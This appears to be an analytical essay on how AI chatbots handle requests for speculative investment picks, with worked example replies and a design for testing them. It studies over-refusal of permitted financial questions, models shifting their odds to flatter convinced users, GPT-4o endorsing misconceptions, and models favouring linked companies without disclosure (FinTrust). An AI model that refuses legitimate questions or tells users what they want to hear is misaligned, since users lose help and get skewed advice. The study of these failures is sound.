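A model that refuses to discuss investments can't name a coin that later collapses or repeat a promoter's claims. It also doesn't have to judge how much a stranger can afford to lose, which models often do badly. Refusing also gives an unhappy user less to sue the developer over. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec.

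People with nobody better to ask lose the most from a refusal. In a 2025 survey that Blumberg cites, more than half of Americans had asked AI for financial advice, while only about 40% have worked with a human adviser. De Silva thinks AI advice is better than what many people rely on now, such as friends, family and simple internet searches. If a model refuses to answer the person with $2,000 and a credit-card debt, they won't hear that paying down the card would save them about $480 a year.

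They may also turn to a worse source, such as an influencer paid to promote a coin. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, warns that overly restrictive answers lead users to give up or look for a way round the restriction. But that paper is about emotionally sensitive conversations. There seems to be no good evidence on where investors go after a refusal, and some may just forget about the coin.

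Refusal makes more sense when other people would bear the loss. If someone who owns a token asks for fifty forum posts by made-up satisfied buyers, the model should decline, regardless of how it handles ordinary investment questions.

### Do disclaimers change what investors do?

A disclaimer alone gives the user as little as a refusal does. Adding one to a fuller answer may make people more careful if the wording is specific. Research on investment warnings suggests that standard wording has very little effect and that specific wording has more.

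Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, had 1,600 people choose 60 times between two simulated funds that differed only in their fees and in random noise. The cheaper fund was always the better choice, but people tended to choose whichever fund had just done well. Those who had never invested in stocks chose the cheaper fund 65.9% of the time with no disclaimer, 66.3% with the standard statement that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, and 89.4% with a statement that pointed out the advantage of low fees. The standard statement even led people with low financial literacy to choose the expensive fund more often. USC Marshall School of Business' *No Guarantee* (2021) describes another study in which the disclosure that US regulators require in fund advertisements failed to counter the bias toward funds that had recently done well.

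*Going beyond 'capital at risk'* (Delias, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) tested warnings on 14,250 people for the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. Participants looked at mock advertisements for stocks and for either crypto or crowdfunding, then advised an imaginary friend who had saved £16,000 towards a house deposit. About a third of those who saw only the standard "Your capital is at risk" noticed no warning. Those who saw it on the crypto advertisement suggested putting an average of £1,608 into crypto. Warnings that investors could lose everything and would probably have no protection cut this amount by 26–33%. Large type and a red background didn't improve people's understanding of crypto's risks unless the wording changed too.

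Even with the best warnings, more than 60% of participants advised a friend who needed the money within a couple of years to put some of it into the high-risk investment. The stronger warnings also made ordinary stocks look safer by comparison. In the crowdfunding test, the share of people who rated stocks at least 6 out of 10 for risk fell from 59% to as low as 46%.

The evidence on disclaimers in AI answers is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said a disclaimer increased their confidence. Where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one, so the question can't have measured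 the influence of disclaimers well.

Warnings can also put people off sensible investments. *How do risk warnings impact investment choice* (2024), by the British industry body TISA, reports that people invested about 14% more when the wording highlighted the higher long-run returns of mainstream investments. A warning that makes an index fund and a memecoin sound equally dangerous could therefore do harm.

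A chatbot can give a more specific warning than an advertisement can, because it can use the person's own figures. It can tell someone with card debt, "If this falls 80%, you'll have $400 left and still owe $3,000," which is far more informative than "Crypto is risky."

### Information without a recommendation

An information-only answer leaves the decision to the user and is less likely than the next two kinds of answer to count as regulated advice. People also seem to mind it much less than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated chatbot replies to questions that could have been asked for harmless or harmful reasons. General information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. However, none of the questions was about investing, and the researchers deliberately made these answers vague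 but cooperative in tone. Part of their appeal may be that users didn't realise the answers left something out. A model that gives only information about a coin should say openly that it can't tell whether the price will rise.

The main objection is that an accurate answer can leave out what matters most. For example, a good explanation of how a token's supply works doesn't help someone whose real problem is credit card debt at 24% interest.

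Neutral discussion can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In one experiment in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), some people with a common misconception about investing talked to a chatbot instructed to correct it, others talked to one instructed only to discuss it, and a comparison group did an unrelated task. Correction moved beliefs by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, relative to the comparison group. Discussion had no measurable effect on average, but 27.6% of that group ended up at least five points more convinced of their mistake, compared with 10.8% of the comparison group.

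One reason may be that GPT-4o sometimes gave answers that agreed with the misconceptions when the researchers questioned it directly. In a separate experiment, the effect of correction was still there ten days later.

Unlike these misconceptions, a prediction that a coin will triple can't yet be judged true or false. But many requests for picks rest on a mistaken belief that a model can correct, such as that a coin must keep rising because it has risen all month. Treating such a belief as one side of a debate may do more harm than not mentioning it.

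### Conditional guidance

The main advantage of conditional guidance is that it takes account of who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to rate the safety of answers to general questions about money and health, first without a profile of the user and then with one. The answers, from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 5 out of 7 without a profile. When the profile described a user with several serious problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation, the same answers scored 3.

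The quality of a personal answer depends on how well the model understands the person. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), people played investors with set preferences. A chatbot interviewed each person, then discussed four stocks with them, and the person ranked the stocks. The correlation between these rankings and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.11 when the chatbot used no personal information, 0.48 when it had understood most of the person's preferences, and −0.23 when it hadn't. Participants rated the personalised and ordinary chatbots about equally on most measures, so they couldn't be relied on to notice bad advice.

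The chatbot was worst at interviewing risk-takers, who are probably the people most likely to ask for a speculative pick. It identified 53% of their preferences, little better than guessing, while a human expert identified 89%. The experiment had only about 60 participants and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, so a current model might do much better.

A model can also go wrong by guessing someone's circumstances from how they write. Blumberg reports that women in Choukhmane and colleagues' study more often used words like "family" and "loan", while men more often used ones like "portfolio" and "crypto", and that women received more cautious advice. Even when the prompts were otherwise identical, the models recommended less stock to women.

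Stating the conditions avoids some of these problems. If a model writes "if you have card debt, pay that first", users with card debt can tell the advice applies to them even if the model has misunderstood everything else about them. Stating conditions also helps when users say too little about themselves. Even when Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each prompt, a judge who knew the full profile rated the answers to vulnerable users as less safe than a judge who didn't.

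The strongest objection to guidance that fits someone's circumstances is that it comes close to legally regulated advice. A developer could reasonably decide the legal risk is too high in some countries. But that would be a reason to get authorisation or change the law, and it doesn't make a less useful answer better for the user.

### Naming a pick

Someone who asks for a name is asking a clear question, and adults can decide for themselves whether to buy a coin. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred full answers over every kind of partial answer or refusal. A large company that a model names may also be a safer investment than whatever an influencer is promoting.

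Naming a pick suggests that the model has a basis for choosing that investment over others, but it almost never has one when the user asks which stock or coin will rise most. Adding "this is only a guess" makes the answer more honest, but the user can still act on the name, and thousands of others may get the same one.

A model can name a pick when the question has an answer it can check. Suppose someone asks which of two funds tracking the same index to buy. If one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.40%, the annual fees on $10,000 are $5 and $40. The model can recommend the first because it tracks the same index for less, and refusing to do so would be unhelpful.

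### When an adult can afford to lose the money

A person with $40,000 in savings, a steady job and no debts might want to gamble $2,000 on a memecoin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because this is supposed to make them better off.

A model isn't being paternalistic when it says it doesn't know which coin will rise, because it has no such knowledge to withhold. Declining to name a thinly traded coin isn't paternalistic either if the aim is to protect other people, who would later buy at an inflated price. But suppose the model knows how to check who owns most of a coin's supply and doesn't tell the person because it disapproves of gambling. The person can still buy the coin but is more likely to lose money. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines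 paternalism broadly enough to include interfering with someone's decision-making, not just their freedom to act. By that definition, withholding the information is paternalistic.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes hard from soft paternalism. Soft paternalists think interference can be justified only if the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. Someone who believes the government insures memecoins hasn't really chosen the risk they are taking, and a model should correct them even if they didn't ask. Once they understand the risk, a soft paternalist has no reason to withhold anything. The position is different if the user seems to be a child or says they can't stop chasing losses.

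Hard paternalists would go further, because they see no reason to let people harm themselves if one can prevent it. Arneson replies first that people have a right to run their own lives, whatever the consequences, and second that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The second point seems especially likely to hold for a chatbot that has only a few sentences of information about each user. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow written principles, includes a similar view among its sample principles. Under it, the model should point out risks a person may have missed and "then respect their choice", without hedging for its own comfort.

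All this assumes that the person can afford the loss, and what people say about that isn't always reliable. British investors have to declare that they are wealthy or experienced enough before they can buy some high-risk products. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which more than half of the people who saw the usual form made this declaration, although a separate survey suggested that only 16% qualified. Asking for written evidence reduced the number of declarations but also made some people give up. The investments were imaginary, so participants had little reason to be careful.

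If a user says they can afford to lose $200, a model can take their word for it. For $20,000, it could ask "What would you have left if this went to zero?", which takes more thought to answer than whether they can afford the loss. If the answer is reassuring, the model should help with the facts and leave the choice to the user, withholding only unsupported predictions and unwarranted praise.

### Five worked cases

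The companies and tokens in these cases are invented. The odds are rough and come from the lognormal model used earlier, with an average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 60% for the stocks and 100% for the memecoin. A language model answering a real request would have to check the volatility of the specific investment.

In the first case, a user writes "should I buy Acme?" and nothing else.

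> I wouldn't put much into Acme. I can't tell whether it will beat the market, and its shares could halve or double within a year. If you have card debt or no emergency savings, I'd deal with that first. Otherwise, I'd keep Acme to about 5% of your investments and put the rest in a broad index fund. When might you need this money?

This answer is more direct than the one OpenAI approves for its own Acme example, but it doesn't predict the price. It also works if the user never replies, because the conditions cover the people the purchase could hurt most. A developer worried about the model giving an opinion on a particular share could drop the first sentence, though the answer would be less clear.

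The second user has $200 they don't need and wants to put it into a memecoin called Snorkelfrog.

> That's fine if you wouldn't mind losing all of it. You'll probably lose money, and the chance of turning $200 into $2,000 within a year is well under 1%. Before buying, I'd check whether a few people own most of the supply and whether ordinary holders are able to sell. I'd also set $200 as the limit now, so you don't add more if the price falls.

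The user has already said that the money is spare, so asking about their pension would be excessive. If earlier messages show nine other $200 bets this month, the model should mention that the total stake is $2,000.

The third user wants to put their entire $8,000 emergency fund into Larkmoor Robotics.

> I wouldn't use this money. You'd need it for rent if you lost your job, and a stock like this has about a one in six chance of halving within a year. There's roughly an 80% chance that you'd end the year with between $3,300 and $15,600. I'd keep the $8,000 in savings, and if you still want some Larkmoor, you could buy it out of your pay with money you could afford to lose. Do you have any other savings?

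The range includes the possible gain because the user already has it in mind and would have reason to distrust an answer that hid it. A firm opening also fits Ross and colleagues' finding that correction works better than neutral discussion, though their experiments didn't test whether people changed their plans, only their beliefs. They also found that arguments pitched below someone's level of knowledge were much less effective at correcting misconceptions, so the model shouldn't explain what a share is to someone who clearly knows.

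If the user has another $50,000 elsewhere, the model should change its advice. If they don't and still want to go ahead, the model can explain how to place the order and what it will cost, and doesn't need to repeat its advice.

The fourth user writes "no disclaimers, just one name."

> A broad index fund. If you mean a single stock or coin, I don't have a name that's better than a random draw.

The second sentence answers the question, so it isn't a disclaimer. A user can tell a model to leave out standard warnings, but asking for a shorter answer doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

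If a user would accept a random pick, the model could offer to draw one from a list they supply. The model would be honest about how it chose, and different lists would spread users across many investments instead of sending them all to one. Some people would still treat the result as a tip, and a regulator might too.

The fifth user has just received a $7,000 bonus and asks which growth stock to buy with $5,000 of it. Their connected accounts show $5,000 of credit-card debt at 24%.

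> I'd put the $5,000 towards your card. Clearing it is certain to save you about $1,200 over the next year. A single growth stock might have a 30% chance of gaining that much, and it's more likely than not to lose money. I'd keep the other $2,000 as a cushion. Were you going to clear the card soon anyway, and do you have savings that aren't linked here?

Repaying the card is the better choice even if the user is right that the stock is promising. At an average return of 15% a year, $5,000 in the stock would earn $750 a year on average, with a large risk of loss. The saving from repaying the card depends on how long the debt would otherwise last. If the user was going to clear it in two months, repaying it now would save only about $200. That would weaken the case for repaying today, but the user would still need the $5,000 for the card and shouldn't put it in a volatile stock in the meantime.

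### What a good answer contains

Each draft starts with a direct reply, because a user who reads only one sentence should get the most useful one. The fact most likely to change a sensible person's decision comes next. For the person with card debt, this is the 24% interest rate, which matters more than any research into the stock. For the person with $200 to spare, it is the poor odds, since nothing in their finances rules out the bet.

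Telling the user the likely range of outcomes is more useful than calling the investment "risky". The model should give the range in dollars where it can, and include both good and bad outcomes.

The model usually needs to ask only one or two questions, since it can cover the rest with conditions such as "if you have no emergency savings". The best question is one whose answer could reverse the advice. If no answer would change the advice, as with the $200, the model shouldn't ask.

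A limit on the amount invested protects the user even if the rest of the answer is wrong. It should depend on how much they can afford to lose, however willing they are to take risks. A percentage is only a starting point. Delias and colleagues note that British rules generally limited ordinary investors to investing 10% of their net assets in crowdfunding shares and bonds. For someone whose only savings are $8,000, that would be $800, or about 12 days of living costs at $2,000 a month.

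One clear warning is enough unless something changes, such as the user raising the stake from $200 to $2,000. Otherwise, a second warning adds no information and takes up space the model could use for facts. In another experiment that Hayes and colleagues describe, a clear summary of the risks improved people's understanding most, while making them tick boxes or type confirmations added little.

### Where reasonable people would still differ

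The hardest case is probably the user who understands the risk and still wants to put their whole emergency fund into Larkmoor. People who strongly value autonomy would have the model help with the order, while those more concerned about welfare would have it stop at the warning. The second group would argue that the user can easily place the order without help and that the developer has no duty to make it easier. Better evidence on how often such users later regret the decision would help, but it wouldn't settle how much their regret should count against their freedom to choose.

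People could also disagree about the 5% limit. It allows someone with $2,000 to bet $100, and even a tenfold gain would leave them only $900 better off. Many young investors feel they need to take big risks to reach their goals, and the limit may seem to rule out their only chance. An adviser would answer that a larger bet is much more likely to set them back than to change their life. Both views can be true, and a model can explain the odds without implying that the cautious choice will get this person everything they want.

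Opinion is also divided on whether a model should pick at random from a user's list. If we treat speculation as entertainment, this is no worse than picking lottery numbers. But lottery players know that nobody can choose better numbers, while many people who ask a chatbot which coin to buy believe it can choose a better one. Whether the offer is harmless therefore depends on whether users believe the disclosure that the pick is random.

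## How can one test whether a model answers these requests well?

People who disagree about the best answer to a risky request can still agree that some answers are bad, and a developer needs to know how often its model gives bad ones. Checking how the investments did after a year is a poor way to judge a single answer, because the result depends almost entirely on luck.

### Why later returns are a poor grade

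Suppose the person whose only reserve is $8,000 asks two models what to do with it. One recommends keeping the money in savings, and the other recommends putting it all into a memecoin. In the lognormal model used earlier, with 100% volatility and an average return of 8% a year, the coin has about a one in three chance of ending the year higher than it started. If it does, a test based on returns will probably rank the reckless answer above the sensible one.

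Comparing more models makes the problem worse. If ten models each made a reckless bet on a different coin, and the coins moved independently, the best of the ten would typically have almost tripled the money, and anyone who looked only at that result would think the model was good at picking investments.

Averaging over many picks reduces the role of luck, but slowly. Suppose random stocks beat the index 45% of the time and a skilled model's picks do so 50% of the time. A standard statistical test would need about 780 independent picks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one pick a month, that would take 65 years. Asking about hundreds of stocks on the same day is quicker, but stocks tend to move together, so those picks would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

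Good returns can also have a simple explanation. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026), a basket of stocks beat the market, but equal weighting did better still. The paper argues that a recommendation has to be valid before its return means anything. For example, nobody can buy a portfolio that adds up to 110% of the client's money. In *PortBench* (2026), a test of portfolio management, models failed to beat simple rules consistently. The paper warns that even a model that passes its stress test may be unsafe in real use.

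Hindsight can also affect a test that isn't meant to measure forecasting. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models disclose conflicts of interest. It paired a company whose share price had risen with one whose price had fallen, and treated the riser as the right choice, although a careful adviser might have had no way of knowing which would rise. But it also told each model that it had an ownership link to one of the companies, and then switched the link to the other. Favouring a company because of an undisclosed link is a fault whichever share price rose. Most models tended to favour the faller once they had a link to it, and none mentioned the link in more than about 14% of its explanations.

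### Building matched requests

Changing one fact and seeing whether the answer changes also works for ordinary requests. Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact portfolio for a client, so a test can't rely on a single correct answer. It can still check whether the advice changes with the facts that should matter.

A tester could start with "I have $8,000. Should I put it into Larkmoor Robotics?" and write versions that differ in one respect.

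| What varies | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Asset: a broad fund, Larkmoor or a memecoin | The range of outcomes, the warning and the suggested limit | The model's willingness to explain the investment |
| Reserves: nothing else, or another $50,000 | Whether the purchase is sensible, and how much to invest | The odds that the price will rise |
| Opinion: neutral, sure of a rise or sure of a fall | Which mistaken beliefs the model corrects | The odds, the risks and the suggested amount |
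| Detail: one line, or a full account of the user's finances | The number of questions and conditions | The advice, once the model has the same facts |

A tester can easily change two things at once by accident. In Powdthavee's fraud experiment, the neutral investor mentioned a stake of $10,000 and the keen investor mentioned no sum. Powdthavee argues that this difference would, if anything, have strengthened the warnings to neutral investors, but identical sums would have avoided the question. Bullish messages also tend to be longer than neutral ones, so the tester can add a harmless sentence to the neutral version to match the length, much as Zhao and colleagues used notes about number formats as a control.

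The information about the investment has to stay fixed too. If a model searches the web on Monday for one version of the request and on Thursday for another, its answers may differ because of news published in between. The tester can supply the same dated documents each time. Using invented companies prevents the model from recalling what happened next, but the test should also include some real ones to detect models' preference for famous names.

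Testing whether a model adapts its advice to a user's savings requires a conversation, because a person with no other savings and a person with another $50,000 can send the same opening message. It would be unfair to mark a model down for giving them the same first reply. The tester gives each simulated user, usually played by a second model, a sheet of facts to reveal only when asked. With a good model, the two people will then end up with different advice, either because it asks about their savings or because it states what its advice depends on.

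Simulated users should sometimes be confused, as real users sometimes are. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, some participants mixed up growth stocks, which people buy for rapid expansion, with value stocks, which look cheap. Others contradicted themselves about which industries they wanted. The chatbot sometimes added to the confusion by inventing preferences for them.

Three assets, two levels of reserves, three opinions and two levels of detail make 36 combinations. Each needs several runs, since a model can answer the same message differently. Powdthavee used 20 runs for each combination. If a model's true refusal rate is 30%, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and about 5 with 100. With 20 runs, the whole test takes 720 conversations per model, which is affordable. The tester should run it on the finished product, with the same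 instructions that are included in real users' chats.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals, as a share of requests that have a safe and useful answer |
| Unsuitable recommendations | Answers that support the purchase, as a share of answers to people who can't afford the loss |
| Missing key risks | Answers that omit a risk from a list that experts agreed in advance |
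| Relevant questions | Conversations in which the model asks for the missing fact most likely to reverse its advice, or makes the advice depend on it |
| Bullish shift | The change in the stated odds or suggested amount when the user sounds convinced |

*OR-Bench* (2024), a test of excessive refusal, uses a common definition of it as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. An investor who asks how memecoin promoters cheat buyers has a similar reason for asking.

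Counting refusals used to be easy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, so searching for one sentence would have caught most of them. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so somebody has to read the answers. An answer that declines to name a coin but explains how to check who owns its supply isn't a refusal, because the user can act on it.

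Unsuitable recommendations are harder to count because models often attach conditions. Powdthavee counted an answer as an endorsement if an ordinary investor would read it as supporting the investment, even if it came with conditions that were easy to meet. "Buy it if you believe in the company" would count, since almost anyone who asks about Larkmoor already believes in it.

A model could avoid missing any risks by attaching twenty warnings to every answer. Powdthavee suggests that standards should set a maximum level of warning as well as a minimum, and legitimate investments such as index funds can help set the maximum. Similarly, a model shouldn't get credit for asking about debts if it learns that the user owes $5,000 on a credit card and then gives the advice it would have given anyway.

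The tester should report both the average bullish shift and its average size, ignoring direction. If a model raises its estimate by 12 percentage points for one stock and lowers it by 12 for another, the average shift is zero even though the user's mood affected both answers.

### Calibrated refusal

Calibrated refusal means that a model refuses more often as the expected harm from answering rises, and less often where information would be useful. A refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a model refuses the right requests. The table gives invented refusal rates for two models.

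| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar index funds is cheaper? | 25% | 0% |
| Is it all right to spend a spare $200 on a memecoin? | 25% | 0% |
| Should I put my emergency fund into Larkmoor? | 25% | 0% |
| Write fifty fake posts that promote my token. | 25% | 100% |

Both models refuse a quarter of the requests overall, but only Model B's refusals are calibrated. Its 0% refusal rate for the emergency fund makes sense, even though that person could lose a lot, because an answer that advises against buying the stock makes the purchase less likely. Expected harm therefore has to mean the harm an answer would add, which can be small even when the investment is very risky.

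Estimating that harm requires knowing what people do with the answer. Suppose 100 people with $2,000 and credit-card debt ask about a coin. After reading a careful answer, 20 of them pay down the card instead of leaving the money in the bank, and save $480 each, or $9,600. Five others buy a coin they would not otherwise have bought, and lose $1,600 each, or $8,000. Answering does slightly more good than harm. If seven people had bought the coin, they would have lost $11,200, and refusing would have been better. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

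### Scoring stated probabilities

When a model gives odds, the Brier score measures how accurate they are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model always states a probability p for events that happen with frequency q, its expected score is:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

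Suppose a model gives a stock a 50% chance of beating the index, but 62% once the user sounds convinced. If such stocks beat the index 45% of the time, the 50% forecast has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.05² + 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.250. The 62% forecast has an expected score of 0.17² + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.276.

The difference looks small because most of both scores comes from uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Even the correct answer of 45% would score 0.2475 on average. Luck can also reverse the order for any one stock. If the stock beats the index, which happens 45% of the time, the 62% forecast scores 0.144 and the 50% forecast scores 0.250, so the flattering answer looks better. A tester would need about 160 independent stocks for an 80% chance of showing that the flattering answer is worse.

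The tester can see the 12-point shift without waiting to find out which estimate was closer. Both users supplied the same facts, so the two estimates can't both be right. This test works only if the convinced user adds no evidence. A user who mentions a new contract, for example, has given the model a legitimate reason to change its estimate.

A model that gave every stock a 45% probability would get a good Brier score without helping anyone choose between them. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the available information may not justify different probabilities. The Brier score also ignores whether the user can afford the loss, so a model that gives accurate probabilities could still give terrible advice.

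Whether a model is overconfident about facts needs a separate test. Hu and colleagues removed the numbers needed to answer 1,000 financial questions. The 11 models they tested still confidently answered between 16% and 38% of the questions. A similar test could ask who owns most of a token's supply without including the answer in the documents provided.

### OpenAI's internal benchmark

OpenAI has tested ChatGPT on personal finance with more than 50 finance professionals, who helped develop the criteria and graded answers to difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for connected accounts, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. Each score is a weighted combination of accuracy and the experts' ratings of quality. OpenAI says a helpful answer should consider someone's income, debts and goals, and be clear about uncertainty and missing information, which fits the measures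 above quite well.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the tasks, the detailed criteria, the weights or how often the experts agreed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any task asked for a speculative pick, whether the 3.5-point gap between the models is larger than the differences between graders, or how a human adviser would have scored.

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. A model that scores 83 on 95% of tasks and zero on the rest averages 79. If the failures are answers that tell people to gamble their emergency savings, the model is much worse than 79 suggests. *ShiJianBench* (2026), which ranks AI investment advisers in simulated conversations about Chinese funds, uses compliance as a gate, so good writing and accurate facts can't make up for an answer that breaks the rules. A test of speculative picks could treat unsuitable recommendations the same way.

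### Advice that builds up over a conversation

A model can also recommend a stock without doing so in any single message. Suppose that, in successive messages, it says that Larkmoor's sales are growing, that people investing for the long term can tolerate large price swings, and that $8,000 is a reasonable first investment, then explains how to place an order. Each message could pass as information, but the user will probably conclude that they should buy Larkmoor.

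In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can detect such advice. The researchers work at the asset manager BlackRock, though the paper gives their own views. They had OpenAI models write artificial conversations of five or ten turns. In some, the user's questions led step by step to an explicit recommendation. In others, the advice was spread over several messages and was clear only when a reader combined them. A judge model then read each whole conversation and decided whether it contained investment advice. The table shows the judge's recall, the share of advice-containing conversations it caught.

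| Conversation | Judge sees no examples | Judge sees six similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, short | 92% | 92% |
| Step by step, long | 75% | 83% |
| Spread out, short | 54% | 83% |
| Spread out, long | 42% | 84% |

Examples helped the judge a great deal. Without them, it missed more than half of the long conversations in which the advice was spread out. It also often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so a company couldn't use its confidence level to decide which conversations a person should check.

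Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a judge that flagged every conversation would score 100%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain advice. A judge with 84% recall finds 420 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, it raises 950 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Li and colleagues don't report false alarms, but they acknowledge that a real product would have to consider them.

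The reference labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. In the paper's example of spread-out advice, the assistant explains bond yields, risk and diversification without naming a bond or learning anything about the user's finances. Many lawyers would probably call that general education. Some of the judge's misses may therefore have been correct decisions, and training a model to avoid such conversations could make it less useful.

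### Public tests of safety and refusal

Public benchmarks mostly cover requests that are easier to classify than requests for speculative picks. For *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned violations of professional codes into requests that a model should refuse. The 911 finance requests are based on the code of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and include one about hiding losses from clients. FinTrust tests whether models will help with ten kinds of financial crime, such as insider trading and money laundering.

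Both tests help find models that assist fraud. But refusal is always the right answer in *TRIDENT*, so a model that refused every question about money would get a perfect score. A developer who used only this test could end up with a chatbot that won't explain what an index fund is.

A test that measured only wrongful refusals would give a perfect score to a model that complied with every request, including harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B did better on both, at 11.1% and 0.3%. A developer may therefore be able to reduce wrongful refusals without making the model more willing to help with fraud.

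*TRIDENT* would pair well with the everyday questions that Kempermann and colleagues used, such as how to decide between investing and paying off debt, or how a nervous beginner should start investing. A model that refuses to answer these is clearly too cautious. Requests for a speculative pick fall between the two sets because they aren't improper, but a careless answer could do serious harm.

### Can a model grade the answers?

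Reading 720 conversations for every new model would take people a long time, so researchers usually have another language model do the grading. They can check it by comparing its grades with another grader's. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each approve 90% of a set of answers and agree with each other on 90% of the set. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so their agreement is 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18. Kappa is the ratio of the two, 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

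Graders agree most when the judgement is simple. GPT-4o and Claude graded the answers in Powdthavee's fraud experiment, and they agreed perfectly on whether an answer contained a warning (κ = 1.00) and closely on how strongly it warned against a fraud (κ = 0.83), but much less on what counted as an endorsement. Ross and Lo had two models judge which of two explanations was better, for example which fitted the client more closely, and the average κ was only 0.44–0.58. A tester will therefore get more reliable results by asking "Does the answer mention that the user could lose everything?" than by asking "Is this good advice?"

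Two models can agree and both be wrong, perhaps because both give long answers higher grades. Human grades are the usual check. Powdthavee planned to compare GPT-4o's grades with people's on 200 answers, but dropped the plan because the experiment needed instant grades to decide which message the investor would send next. GPT-4o also had information on whether the investor was neutral or keen, which could have affected how it graded the warnings. A tester measuring the bullish shift can avoid this by removing the user's message before grading the answer.

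*ShiJianBench* was more careful. It compared the model's grades with human ones only after experts had revised the grading guidelines and several people had scored the same conversations and discussed their disagreements. This takes longer, but the graded conversations can be reused for every later model until the guidelines change.

### When experts disagree

Human experts don't always agree either. Hui and colleagues kept a request only if all three experts approved it. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the difficult cases. A test of investment requests that did the same would probably lose the user who understands the risk and still wants help to invest an emergency fund. A model could then score very well without being tested on the decision people care about most.

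The tester could keep cases where experts disagree and grade only the parts they agree on. For example, experts may disagree about whether the model should help place the order, but agree that it must mention the rent and must not exaggerate the odds. For the amount to invest, the tester could accept a range. If experts' limits for one stock run from 0% to 10% of someone's investments, an answer of 5% passes and one of 60% fails.

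Institutions may also need different standards. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) argues that no single answer key serves every user in finance, and generates grading criteria that an institution can inspect and control. A broker permitted to give advice could then expect its assistant to be more definite than a general-purpose chatbot. But a company could also write criteria its own model already meets, so it would help if companies published their criteria along with their scores.

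One can test a model's advice against economic theory instead of expert opinion. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated the best possible saving and investment decisions for simulated people, and compared the model's advice with those. This gives a precise answer, but the answer depends on the assumptions. Their calculation assumes that people following the best plan hold no single stocks or crypto, so it can't show when a $200 bet is reasonable entertainment.

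### Measuring what users do next

Users' satisfaction isn't good evidence that the advice was sound. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants' stock rankings were closer to an expert's on average after they talked to a personalised chatbot than after they talked to an ordinary one. But they rated their satisfaction with the personalised chatbot at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and with the ordinary one at 5.3, a difference that could be chance.

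Participants were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot again than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9), but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to the extroverted one (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). Only 31 people took part in that comparison, so the gap in correlation may be due to chance. Still, a developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that seemed to help less.

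These participants were mostly playing a role for £10 an hour, with none of their own savings at stake. A better trial would recruit people already considering a speculative purchase, randomly assign them different kinds of answer, and check what they did a month later. It could compare a refusal, general information and conditional guidance. Chatbots already give all three, so researchers wouldn't have to give anyone deliberately bad advice, which would be unethical.

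Researchers could record what share of their savings people put into one stock or token, whether they paid down expensive debt and whether they could still cover next month's bills. Profit shouldn't be the main measure because it depends heavily on luck. Researchers could also ask people who received a refusal where they went next, which would begin to fill the gap in the evidence about whether refusing protects people or sends them to an influencer.

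Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of people who get general information put more than a tenth of their savings into one token, and conditional guidance reduces this to 15%. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If participants agreed to link their accounts and share the data, researchers could see what they bought, although some people would buy tokens through accounts they hadn't linked.

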